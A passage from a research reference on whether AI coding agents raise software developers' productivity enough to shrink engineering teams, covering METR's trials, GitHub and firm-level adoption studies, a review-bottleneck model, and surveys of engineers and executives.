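In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or newer projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

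The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that METR did not conclude that AI gave an 18% boost, though some people reported the result that way. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because the comparison without AI broke down.

The first problem was recruitment. More developers than before said they wouldn't do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost many of those who expected AI to help them most. One returning developer was torn about taking part because "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

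Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, because a coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours with AI. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks to the trial, the measured reduction is 10%.

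The problem also affected the tasks that developers did submit, even though these were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made working time hard to define. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes, and then spends another ten checking the agent's work. The task has taken 70 minutes by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, so counting all 70 would hide most of the gain. Some participants worked this way and said they had trouble reporting their time.

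METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, and METR's first trial had shown that they could badly misjudge AI's effect on their speed.

An outside reanalysis of METR's published data partly tests this assumption. AI reduced time per task by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. Developers' predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, though the actual savings were modest. Results also varied between developers, with an estimated reduction of 25% for the one who gained most.

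The analyst then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%. This is a rough guess, because the analyst deliberately made choices that favoured large effects and didn't estimate the uncertainty, and nobody can calculate the times of tasks that weren't submitted. If the missing tasks are mostly like the 20-hour one, even 20% is too low.

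However, a large saving on such a task may be worth less than it seems. Some participants said they chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents. If someone would never have spent 20 hours on a task by hand, doing it in two hours with AI doesn't save the project 18 hours of work. The same problem applies to Sumner's port of Bun.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to work without AI for a while. Giving participants fixed tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but would be less realistic. Assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or none would also stop them from holding back individual tasks, but would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users. METR also plans to use activity data and questionnaires, and it ran a survey in 2026.

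### Trials from the second half of 2026

Some newer trials give every participant an AI tool. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their code, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The researchers chose this design over a no-AI group partly because participants told not to use AI often use it anyway. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

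Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete programs. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, former agent users did worse. The project was only a small game, but the result suggests a drawback that timing the task would not reveal. If a company keeps fewer engineers and each understands less of the code, repairs could become harder even though new features arrive sooner.

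*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared a handful of developers at a robotics company working with and without an AI agent. On the first of two test days, those with the agent were no faster on any task. On one task, both developers with the agent ran out of time after 60 minutes, while the two without it finished in 38 and 42 minutes. With so few people, the result only weakly suggests that agents may still struggle in specialised fields.

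AI may also speed up the work that comes before coding. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment with product managers and designers, found that AI design tools reduced the time for a set of tasks by about 20%. The result does not directly apply to engineers, though faster design could give them more to build.

Since most developers now use AI, companies increasingly have to choose between tools. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that comparing AI with no AI doesn't help them choose. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) describes a controlled study that compared agents with older assistants. Agents reduced the effort needed and completed some tasks that people might not have managed alone, but users had trouble understanding what the agents had done.

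### How the trials fit the wider literature

The trials of 2022 to 2025 differ in almost everything that could affect the result, so the table doesn't show a trend over time.

| Trial | Tools from | Participants and work | Measured effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 | 95 freelancers, one set task | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 4,867 company developers, normal work | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
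| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | 16 experts, their own tasks | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, returning developers | From August 2025 | 10 experts, tasks they chose to submit | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new developers | From August 2025 | 47 developers, tasks they chose to submit | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

Only the returning developers allow a rough before-and-after comparison, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks the second time. The change from 19% more time to 18% less is consistent with a large improvement in the tools, but it isn't enough to measure that improvement.

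*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. The measures varied too much to combine into an average effect, so the review tallied results by direction in the 27 studies that explicitly examined productivity. Of those 167 results, 63% were positive, 23% neutral, 10% negative and the rest mixed.

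Positive results made up 71% of results based on people's perceptions and 55% of those based on objective measures. One reason may be the wording of the questions, since someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse. METR's early-2025 result is unusual but not unique, since 11 of the 77 objective results were negative. These counts don't reflect the size of each effect, and several results can come from the same study.

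Three-quarters of the studies in the review observed people only once. Such a study can measure how long a change takes to write, but not whether it is still easy to maintain a year later.

### From faster tasks to smaller teams

Even a reliable task-level trial would cover only part of the job. METR's tasks, for example, didn't include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs. Suppose AI reduces the time for tasks like METR's by 18%. Coding, debugging and running tests took 53% of the week in the survey of 21 developers described earlier, so the saving would be about 9.5% of their working time. A team of 100 could then do the same work with nine or ten fewer people, provided that the rest of the job didn't grow. If the saving applied only to coding, which took 11% of working time in the Microsoft survey, the team could lose about two people.

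Engineers who use AI may submit more pull requests, which their colleagues then have to review. In a trial, some of those colleagues are in the comparison group. The extra reviewing leaves them less time for their own code, which makes AI look more effective than it is. When the whole company adopts AI, everyone has more to review. Trials can also underestimate the effect of AI, because a company that reorganised its work around agents might gain more than one that gave them to a few people for a few months.

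Time saved on a task doesn't necessarily lead to more released software. The engineer may write more thorough tests, start something less important, wait for a reviewer, or go home earlier. Most of the surveys reviewed in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) dealt with immediate productivity or single tasks rather than maintainability or results for the organisation.

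None of these trials changed the size of teams, so they didn't test whether teams could be smaller. A company with 40 similar teams of ten could test this by choosing 20 at random, moving two engineers out of each, and comparing the two sets of teams on features, outages and revenue over the following year or longer. If engineers' output varies as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of half the average, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 5% between the two sets. The company could probably detect a 20% loss of output, but not a 5% one.

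If every team used AI, this experiment would show whether eight engineers are enough today, but not whether AI is the reason, because eight might have been enough before AI. To find out, researchers would need other teams to work without AI for a year, and many of METR's developers were unwilling to do that even for half of their tasks.

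## Activity records from many developers and firms

Studies based on records of ordinary work compare people's work before and after they adopt an AI tool, so no one has to give up AI. They can cover thousands of developers or hundreds of companies. But the tool isn't assigned at random, so researchers have to assume something about what adopters would have done without it.

### Event studies and staggered adoption

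In an event study, researchers line up developers' histories so that week 0 is the week each developer adopted a tool, whether that was in May or October. They then average the developers' output for each week before and after adoption. Because part of any rise might have happened anyway, they subtract the change in a comparison group of similar developers who didn't adopt the tool, much as He and colleagues compared adopters with their coworkers.

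This assumes that, without the tool, the adopters would have changed as much as the comparison group did, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before adoption, but that check won't reveal other causes that arise in the week of adoption. For example, a developer may well install an AI tool on the day they start a large project.

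Staggered difference-in-differences uses differences in adoption dates. If one company adopts coding agents in March and another in September, the second can serve as a comparison for the first until September. Subtracting the second company's change in output from the first's removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as a recession, as well as any fixed difference between them. The method assumes that the date of adoption is unrelated to how each company's output would have changed anyway. It fails if companies tend to buy agents just as they start to expand, or if engineers at the comparison company are already using AI privately.

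### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used event studies of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to examine three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot offered in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. "Sync" agents edit files and run code while the developer watches. "Async" agents take a task, work on it alone and return a pull request.

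Microsoft gave the researchers confidential records of who used Copilot. Users of other tools left traces in public code. Claude Code, for example, reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer who commits one has presumably started using it.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had made a similar number of commits over the same weeks one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI in the adopter's own year probably use it without leaving a public trace. They also required each comparison developer to have opened a pull request on the matching date, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. If activity grew faster during 2025 than during 2024 for reasons other than AI, the estimated effect of AI would include the difference.

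The table gives the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure per developer | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All three combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
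| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | 1.3 times |

A company could cut 94% of its engineers if lines of code were a fair measure of output, 64% if commits were, and 23% if releases were.

The last column adds up three separately estimated effects. For lines, increases of 228%, 741% and 658% add up to 1,627%, which would bring output to 17.3 times its original level. Nobody observed a group of developers whose output rose that much. The sum for releases includes nothing for async agents, which can't publish releases themselves, though their code may have contributed to some.

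The percentages are also averages across developers, so someone who commits rarely counts as much as someone who commits often. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. The least active quarter of sync agent users averaged 0.4 commits a week and gained 217%, while the most active quarter averaged about 21 and gained 62%. Weighting each quarter by its earlier commits gives a gain of about 70% instead of 109%. The lower figure is probably closer to what a company of full-time engineers could expect.

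### Checks on the estimates

To test whether busy spells explain the gains, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Commits rose by 14% after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, which could be chance, and by 23% after they adopted Docker. Even if busy spells caused the whole Docker increase, subtracting it would leave a gain of 86% for sync agents.

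The timing also suggests that AI caused much of the increase in commits. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. The effect of the 2022 version of Copilot, whose model didn't change during the study, didn't rise in this way.

The result for releases is much less certain. Releases rose by 20% after developers adopted sync agents and by 12% after they adopted Docker, a difference that chance could explain. The effect also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly changed among users of OpenAI's Codex or Copilot's sync agent.

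But counting releases may understate output. The measure is the number of projects that published a release in a given week, out of those the developer had worked on in the previous twelve weeks. A team that releases every Friday gets the same score whether the release contains one new feature or five. The estimate also leaves out most developers, because it covers only those with a release in the weeks before adoption.

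Demirer and colleagues had almost no direct information about quality. They also used only public code, so they couldn't see most commercial software. In November 2025, public traces identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's async agent, though they captured 73% of those people's use of it.

### More apps but no more use

App stores track software released to the public. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play had declined for years, but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

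Ratings and downloads didn't rise in proportion to the number of new apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals were roughly stable on the two phone stores and kept falling on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

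The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They rule out a third, that the new apps mainly gave people better alternatives to existing ones, arguing that such apps would have attracted at least a small audience. Ruling it out seems too strong, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rises by a third.

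App counts are also weak evidence about professional teams, because some of the new apps probably come from people who aren't developers. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes tools that let such people generate whole applications from a description.

### Why faster coding may add little output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the idea of a weak link. If software has to pass through several stages, speeding up one of them helps only until another holds up the work. They describe each stage with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which in slightly simplified notation is:

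Y = [a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the stage's output, X is the material from the previous stage, such as code written with AI, and H is the human effort that turns it into something finished. The weight a sets how much X matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is close to zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. When σ is very large, either input can replace the other.

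Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, and measure both in units that make them equal to 1 before AI. Output is then also 1. If AI multiplies X by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the formula becomes:

Y = [½ × A^(−3) + ½]^(−1/3)

If A is 3, the term A^(−3) is 1/27, the bracket is 0.519, and Y is 1.24. Tripling the code therefore raises output by about 24%. If A grows without limit, A^(−3) shrinks to zero and Y approaches the cube root of 2, which is 1.26. Unlimited code would therefore raise output by only 26%, enough to produce the same output with 21% fewer staff.

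| Increase in the AI-assisted input | Gain in output, equal weights | Gain in output, weight of 0.75 on the AI-assisted input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 21% | 43% |
| 3 times | 24% | 53% |
| 10 times | 26% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 59% |

Equal weights simplify the calculation, but Demirer and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.75, which raises the limit for a single stage to 59%. In their full model, code passes through five more stages before release, and each stage reduces the gain. Given autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the model predicts about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Unlimited lines would also give about 9%, so in this model writing code had almost stopped limiting releases by 2022.

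Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have identified the true production process. They estimated two numbers from five data points, all for autocomplete. Those points resemble the results for Docker. After its adoption, lines rose by 183%, commits by 23% and releases by 12%. Docker doesn't write code, so the increases may get smaller from lines to releases partly because of the measures themselves. Teams rarely multiply their releases, but a single large file can multiply a developer's lines for the week.

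This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 0.25, but a weaker one to doubt that later stages limit output. The formula for unchanged overhead at the start of this reference leads to a similar conclusion without using an elasticity. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of software development effort. Doubling the speed of that part would raise output by 14% to 21%.

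### What would loosen the limit

The 26% limit holds only if human effort at the next stage stays fixed, but engineers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing. If human effort at that stage rises by 20% while the amount of code triples, output in the example with equal weights rises by 48% instead of 24%.

Agents that review code could have a much larger effect. If they doubled review capacity while other agents tripled the amount of code written, output would be 2.3 times its original level. Better code would also help, because each change would need less checking. The company that He and colleagues studied was already using AI to review most of its pull requests. But AI review increases capacity only to the extent that people can safely skip the checks it replaces.

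The elasticity could also change as companies reorganise their work, and small errors in estimating it can change the limit a great deal. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the limit from 26% to 100%, and one of 0.75 would raise it to 700%.

Agents already seem to help beyond writing code. Demirer and colleagues used the model to predict the effect of a sync agent that only wrote code. The measured gains in files, commits and pull requests were all well above the prediction. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can relieve a bottleneck that doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. That condition excludes much of the work on old products like those in METR's first trial.

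### Records from 718 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies commercial software, which the GitHub data mostly miss. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events, such as commits, completed tasks and meetings, from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

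Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences. In earlier work with Jellyfish, they dated a firm's adoption from when it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. They argue that this date depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which should have little to do with the firm's growth. This is plausible, but firms that approve tools quickly may also be better at other things.

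AI assistants had small effects, and only a 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are averages over everyone at a firm that adopted agents, including people who did not use them. If half the engineers used agents and wrote 60% more code, the firm's total would rise by 30%.

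Firms also record their work as issues, which are tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The number of resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The result was similar for "epics", which are whole features or projects.

If resolved issues are a fair measure and output per engineer rose by 12%, a firm could produce the same output with at most 11% fewer engineers. If the gain were 30%, as the line counts might suggest, it could do so with 23% fewer engineers.

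Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff and of more than 13.8% in engineers. Firms could therefore have made the whole 11% cut in engineers without the study detecting it. The limit for total staff doesn't rule out that cut either, because if a quarter of a firm's staff are engineers, dismissing 11% of them reduces the total by only 2.75%.

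The 11% figure also assumes that the number of engineers stayed the same, because Chen and Stratton's limit of 12% applies to the firm's total output. In the most extreme case consistent with the data, issues would have risen by 12% while the number of engineers fell by 13.8%, so output per engineer would have risen by 30%. Both figures are unlikely to be at the edge of their ranges, but smaller changes in the same direction are possible.

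### Are resolved issues a fair measure of output?

Counting resolved issues has several advantages over counting lines of code or pull requests. Firms mark an issue as resolved once the work is in use, so the count leaves out abandoned code. Engineers can't raise it by writing longer programs. It also covers private software, which has no public releases to count.

Issues vary in size, however, and AI could change how much work people put into each one. If engineers do 15% more work but the average issue becomes 10% larger, the issue count rises by less than 5%. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue. The average prediction didn't change after firms adopted AI, which is good evidence against a large shift towards bigger tasks.

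The check can't reveal extra work that an issue doesn't ask for. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may be using the time they save for testing, more careful review or cleaning up old code. Its earlier research found 18% more code in pull requests written with AI, and some of that code might be extra tests. An engineer with an agent may also fix a small fault in ten minutes without opening an issue, and the count would miss the repair.

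Planning can also limit the number of issues a team resolves. If a product manager prepares 30 issues for each two-week period and the team now finishes them in eight days, it will still resolve only 30 per period until the manager prepares more. Jellyfish lists requirements and design decisions among the things that may be delaying firms.

Why the count is flat matters for staffing. If engineers finish early and wait for more work, the company could manage with fewer, but if finished code is waiting for engineers to review it, dismissing engineers would make the delay worse.

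Resolved issues therefore seem a reasonable measure of planned work, and the evidence against a 30% rise in planned work is fairly strong. The number of resolved issues is a poor measure of quality and of small, unplanned improvements.

### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton's other results suggest that code is waiting for review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes.

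Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article the magazine labels as AI-generated, gives more details from the study. Requested changes per pull request nearly doubled, while pull request size stayed flat. One junior engineer could produce many commits quickly, but the only colleague allowed to approve them looked at the work about once a week.

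The extra rounds of review may matter more than the extra code. Suppose a company's reviewers have time for 48 readings a week. Engineers submit 40 pull requests and one in five needs a second reading, so the reviewers just keep up. With agents, engineers submit 49 and two in five need a second reading, which requires about 69 readings. With time for only 48, the reviewers can finish about 34 pull requests a week, six fewer than before.

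In this example, hiring a few more reviewers would help less than getting agents to write code that passes the first time. If one in five still needed a second reading, the same reviewers could finish all of the original 40.

The cause is uncertain because, as Pipeline Mag points out, some firms introduced stricter approval rules after outages, which would also lead to more requests for changes. If AI-written code caused the outages, the stricter rules are partly an effect of AI; otherwise, they are a separate cause.

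A company can also clear its review queue by checking less, as the company studied by He and colleagues did. Review doesn't seem to have limited that company's output much, but the long-term harm from the lighter checks isn't known.

One chief technology officer described similar pressure to LeadDev, saying that review now takes up about half of a developer's job and that open pull requests have grown from three or four to more than 20. This is one manager's estimate, but it is far above the three hours a week that respondents reported in the 2025 survey described earlier. If review does take half of the job, even instant coding could at most double output, unless review also gets faster.

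### Data from companies that sell measurement

Several companies publish results from their customers' records. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools* reports figures from DX and Faros AI, and O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* discusses data from CircleCI.

| Company | What it sells | Data | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DX | Surveys and analytics about developers' work | 4.2 million developers | AI wrote 26.9% of the code in use |
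| Faros AI | Analytics for engineering departments | Over 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams | Teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests; review time rose by 91%; DORA measures didn't change |
| CircleCI | A service that builds and tests code automatically | 28 million automated runs | Much activity on separate copies of the code, but flat or falling activity on the main version |

The Faros and CircleCI results resemble Chen and Stratton's, with much more code at the start of the process and little change at the end. All these companies stand to gain from that conclusion, because executives who believe that AI spending isn't producing results have a reason to buy analytics that might show why, or a service that gets code tested and released.

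The comparisons are also weaker than Chen and Stratton's. Teams that use AI heavily may have had more work to begin with, which could account for part of the 98%. CircleCI counts automated runs, and an agent may run the tests twenty times while working on one change. Activity on separate copies can therefore rise steeply even if people don't intend to release more changes. DX's 26.9% is the share of code written by AI, so it has the same problem as the shares that Google and Snap announced.

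The Faros figures are also hard to reconcile with other estimates of review time. Michels and colleagues cite records from teams in which review time rose by 441%, almost five times the increase Faros reported. One possible reason is that some systems count the hours a pull request spends waiting, while others count only the time someone spends reading it. If a request waits two days for a 20-minute review, the first method gives 48 hours and the second gives 20 minutes. A longer wait delays releases, but it doesn't necessarily take more of reviewers' time.

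Michels and colleagues put vendor publications in their lowest category of evidence. They also notice that AI's measured effect tends to shrink as studies cover more of the work, and suggest that the gains are real for new code but shrink or reverse in mature codebases. No study in their review was designed to test this. A study by He and colleagues found larger gains in newer codebases, which fits the suggestion, but the finding comes from a single company.

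### Models released after March 2026

Most of these results describe tools that are already old. Demirer and colleagues' estimates for developers use data up to the beginning of February 2026. Their long-run results cover the 21st to 30th week after adoption, so they exclude anyone who adopted after early September 2025. The data in the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper end in March 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

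Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that Chen and Stratton updated their study on 14 November 2026. The new version covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data through August 2026. Woodruff had argued that developers were producing code faster than anyone could read it, and writes that the update supports this view. The update's estimates may differ from the August estimates given here and should take precedence.

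The newer months matter because the effect of agents has changed over time. Commits jumped within weeks of Opus 4.5's release. A model that wrote more code of the same quality would mostly lengthen the queue for review, whereas one whose code needed fewer corrections could shorten it. In Chen and Stratton's data, better code should appear as fewer requests for revisions, followed by more resolved issues.

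## What engineers and executives report

Counts of commits and resolved issues don't show what the work was worth, and researchers usually analyse such records months later. Surveys are quick and cheap, and researchers can use them to ask about value directly. They can also question the people who decide how many engineers to employ.

To estimate how coding agents affected their work in March, an engineer who used them all month has to imagine which tasks they would have attempted without agents, how long each would have taken, and what they would have left undone. This is hard to do accurately, and there is no record to check the answer against. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

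### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. The largest group was 129 academics and doctoral students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed companies or teams. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR also asked about value in three ways, meaning whatever the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

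AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because they take on new tasks that AI makes quick. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and does everything else at the old pace. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But if nobody needed the dashboard, the week contains only 36 hours of useful work, and its value is 10% lower than it would have been without AI. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

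METR (2026) works through a less extreme case in a separate note. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours by hand or one hour with AI. The value of the day is the square root of the product of the two counts, so the engineer needs some of both. The best mix is four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with AI. The last column of the table is g/(1+g) for each gain g.

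| What the comparison holds fixed | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain | Cut in headcount it would permit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old tasks (4 documents, 0.8 pull requests) | 8 | 4.8 | 67% | 40% |
| The value of the new day's work | 17.9 | 8 | 124% | 55% |
| The new tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 24 | 8 | 200% | 67% |

The gain in value lies between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly. In practice, they may not do either.

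When a company says it can build the same software with fewer engineers, it is referring to the tasks they did before AI, where the gain is smallest. An engineer who reports working three times as fast is probably thinking of last month's work, much of which they chose because AI was available. In this example, a manager who applied the engineer's figure to the old workload would cut 67% of the team, when only 40% could be cut without reducing that workload.

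### Copies of yourself

One of METR's questions about value is close to a question about headcount. METR asked respondents how many people with the same skills and knowledge, but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. If the answer is two, a company needs half as many people with AI to get the same value. If it is 1.4, the company needs 29% fewer.

METR also asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. It expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people have to divide the work and coordinate, but the answers weren't clearly higher. The remaining question asked what fraction of the value respondents would have produced without AI. The answers should have been roughly the reciprocal of the answers in months, but they weren't. Respondents' answers to the different questions were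 moderately correlated, so they weren't guessing at random, but the permitted cut still varies from 29% to 50% depending on the wording alone.

The question also treats each engineer separately, so adding up a team's answers would leave out the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra code.

### Who answered

METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had stronger opinions about AI than the rest. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Academics and PhD students, whose work differs from maintaining a company's product, made up 37% of the sample.

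Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it examined. They know about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate, or corrected too much. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

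Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The rise is plausible given how much the tools improved. But the figure for 2025 is close to what the developers in METR's trial mistakenly believed at the time, so respondents may be making the same mistake from memory.

### Anthropic's poll of its research staff

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 people, the median respondent reported four times as much output with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as with no AI. That is twice METR's highest median for value. The question covered only projects that respondents would have been working on regardless, which should exclude Cadillac tasks, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still think of their current tasks.

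Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact question, and because METR has shown that developers can overestimate the effect of AI. It doesn't say how much lower, and it still finds the overall claim plausible. Its research staff were also using one of Anthropic's own models, which few outsiders had, so their answers are weak evidence about ordinary software teams.

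Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead estimated the gain from Anthropic's code output. The estimate assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.8. Kwa lowers this to between 2.3 and 2.7 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and settles on about 2.5. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

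Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but Kwa acknowledges that some may write more code because it has become fun. METR's staff have their own examples of barely useful code, such as code that redoes a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

The fourfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. That pace depends on computing power as well, so Kwa estimates it with a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, which raises the gain per researcher to the power of 0.55. By this formula, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by 2.1 times and a gain of 2.8 times would speed it up by 1.8 times, so only the smaller gain is compatible with Anthropic's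 statement.

### What executives say has happened so far

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) ran the best survey of executives, reported in *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they questioned senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, mostly through panels run by central banks. They asked how adopting AI had affected the number of employees over the past three years, and how it had affected the volume of sales per employee. Respondents chose among five answers, from a large negative effect (more than 5%) to a large positive one.

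| | Past three years | Next three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms reporting or expecting no effect on employment | Over 90% | 63% |
| Firms reporting or expecting no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on employment | About zero | −0.7% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.3% | +1.4% |

The survey covers the whole economy. British firms in information and communications, the sector that includes software, reported a productivity gain of 0.8% and expected another 2.8%. Even these gains are far smaller than those engineers report for themselves. British firms that expected AI to reduce employment expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people rather than from departures.

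The 90% figure has since appeared in headlines, such as Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). That article was published in August, when the answers were seven to nine months old. The answers also covered a three-year period that was mostly before coding agents came into wide use.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025 and also found small effects. They estimate that AI will reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with large firms cutting jobs and small ones adding a few. They asked the executives which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. The executives mentioned replacement about 60 times for every 100 mentions of enhancement in computing jobs, compared with about 200 times in office and administrative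 jobs.

### Cuts made in anticipation

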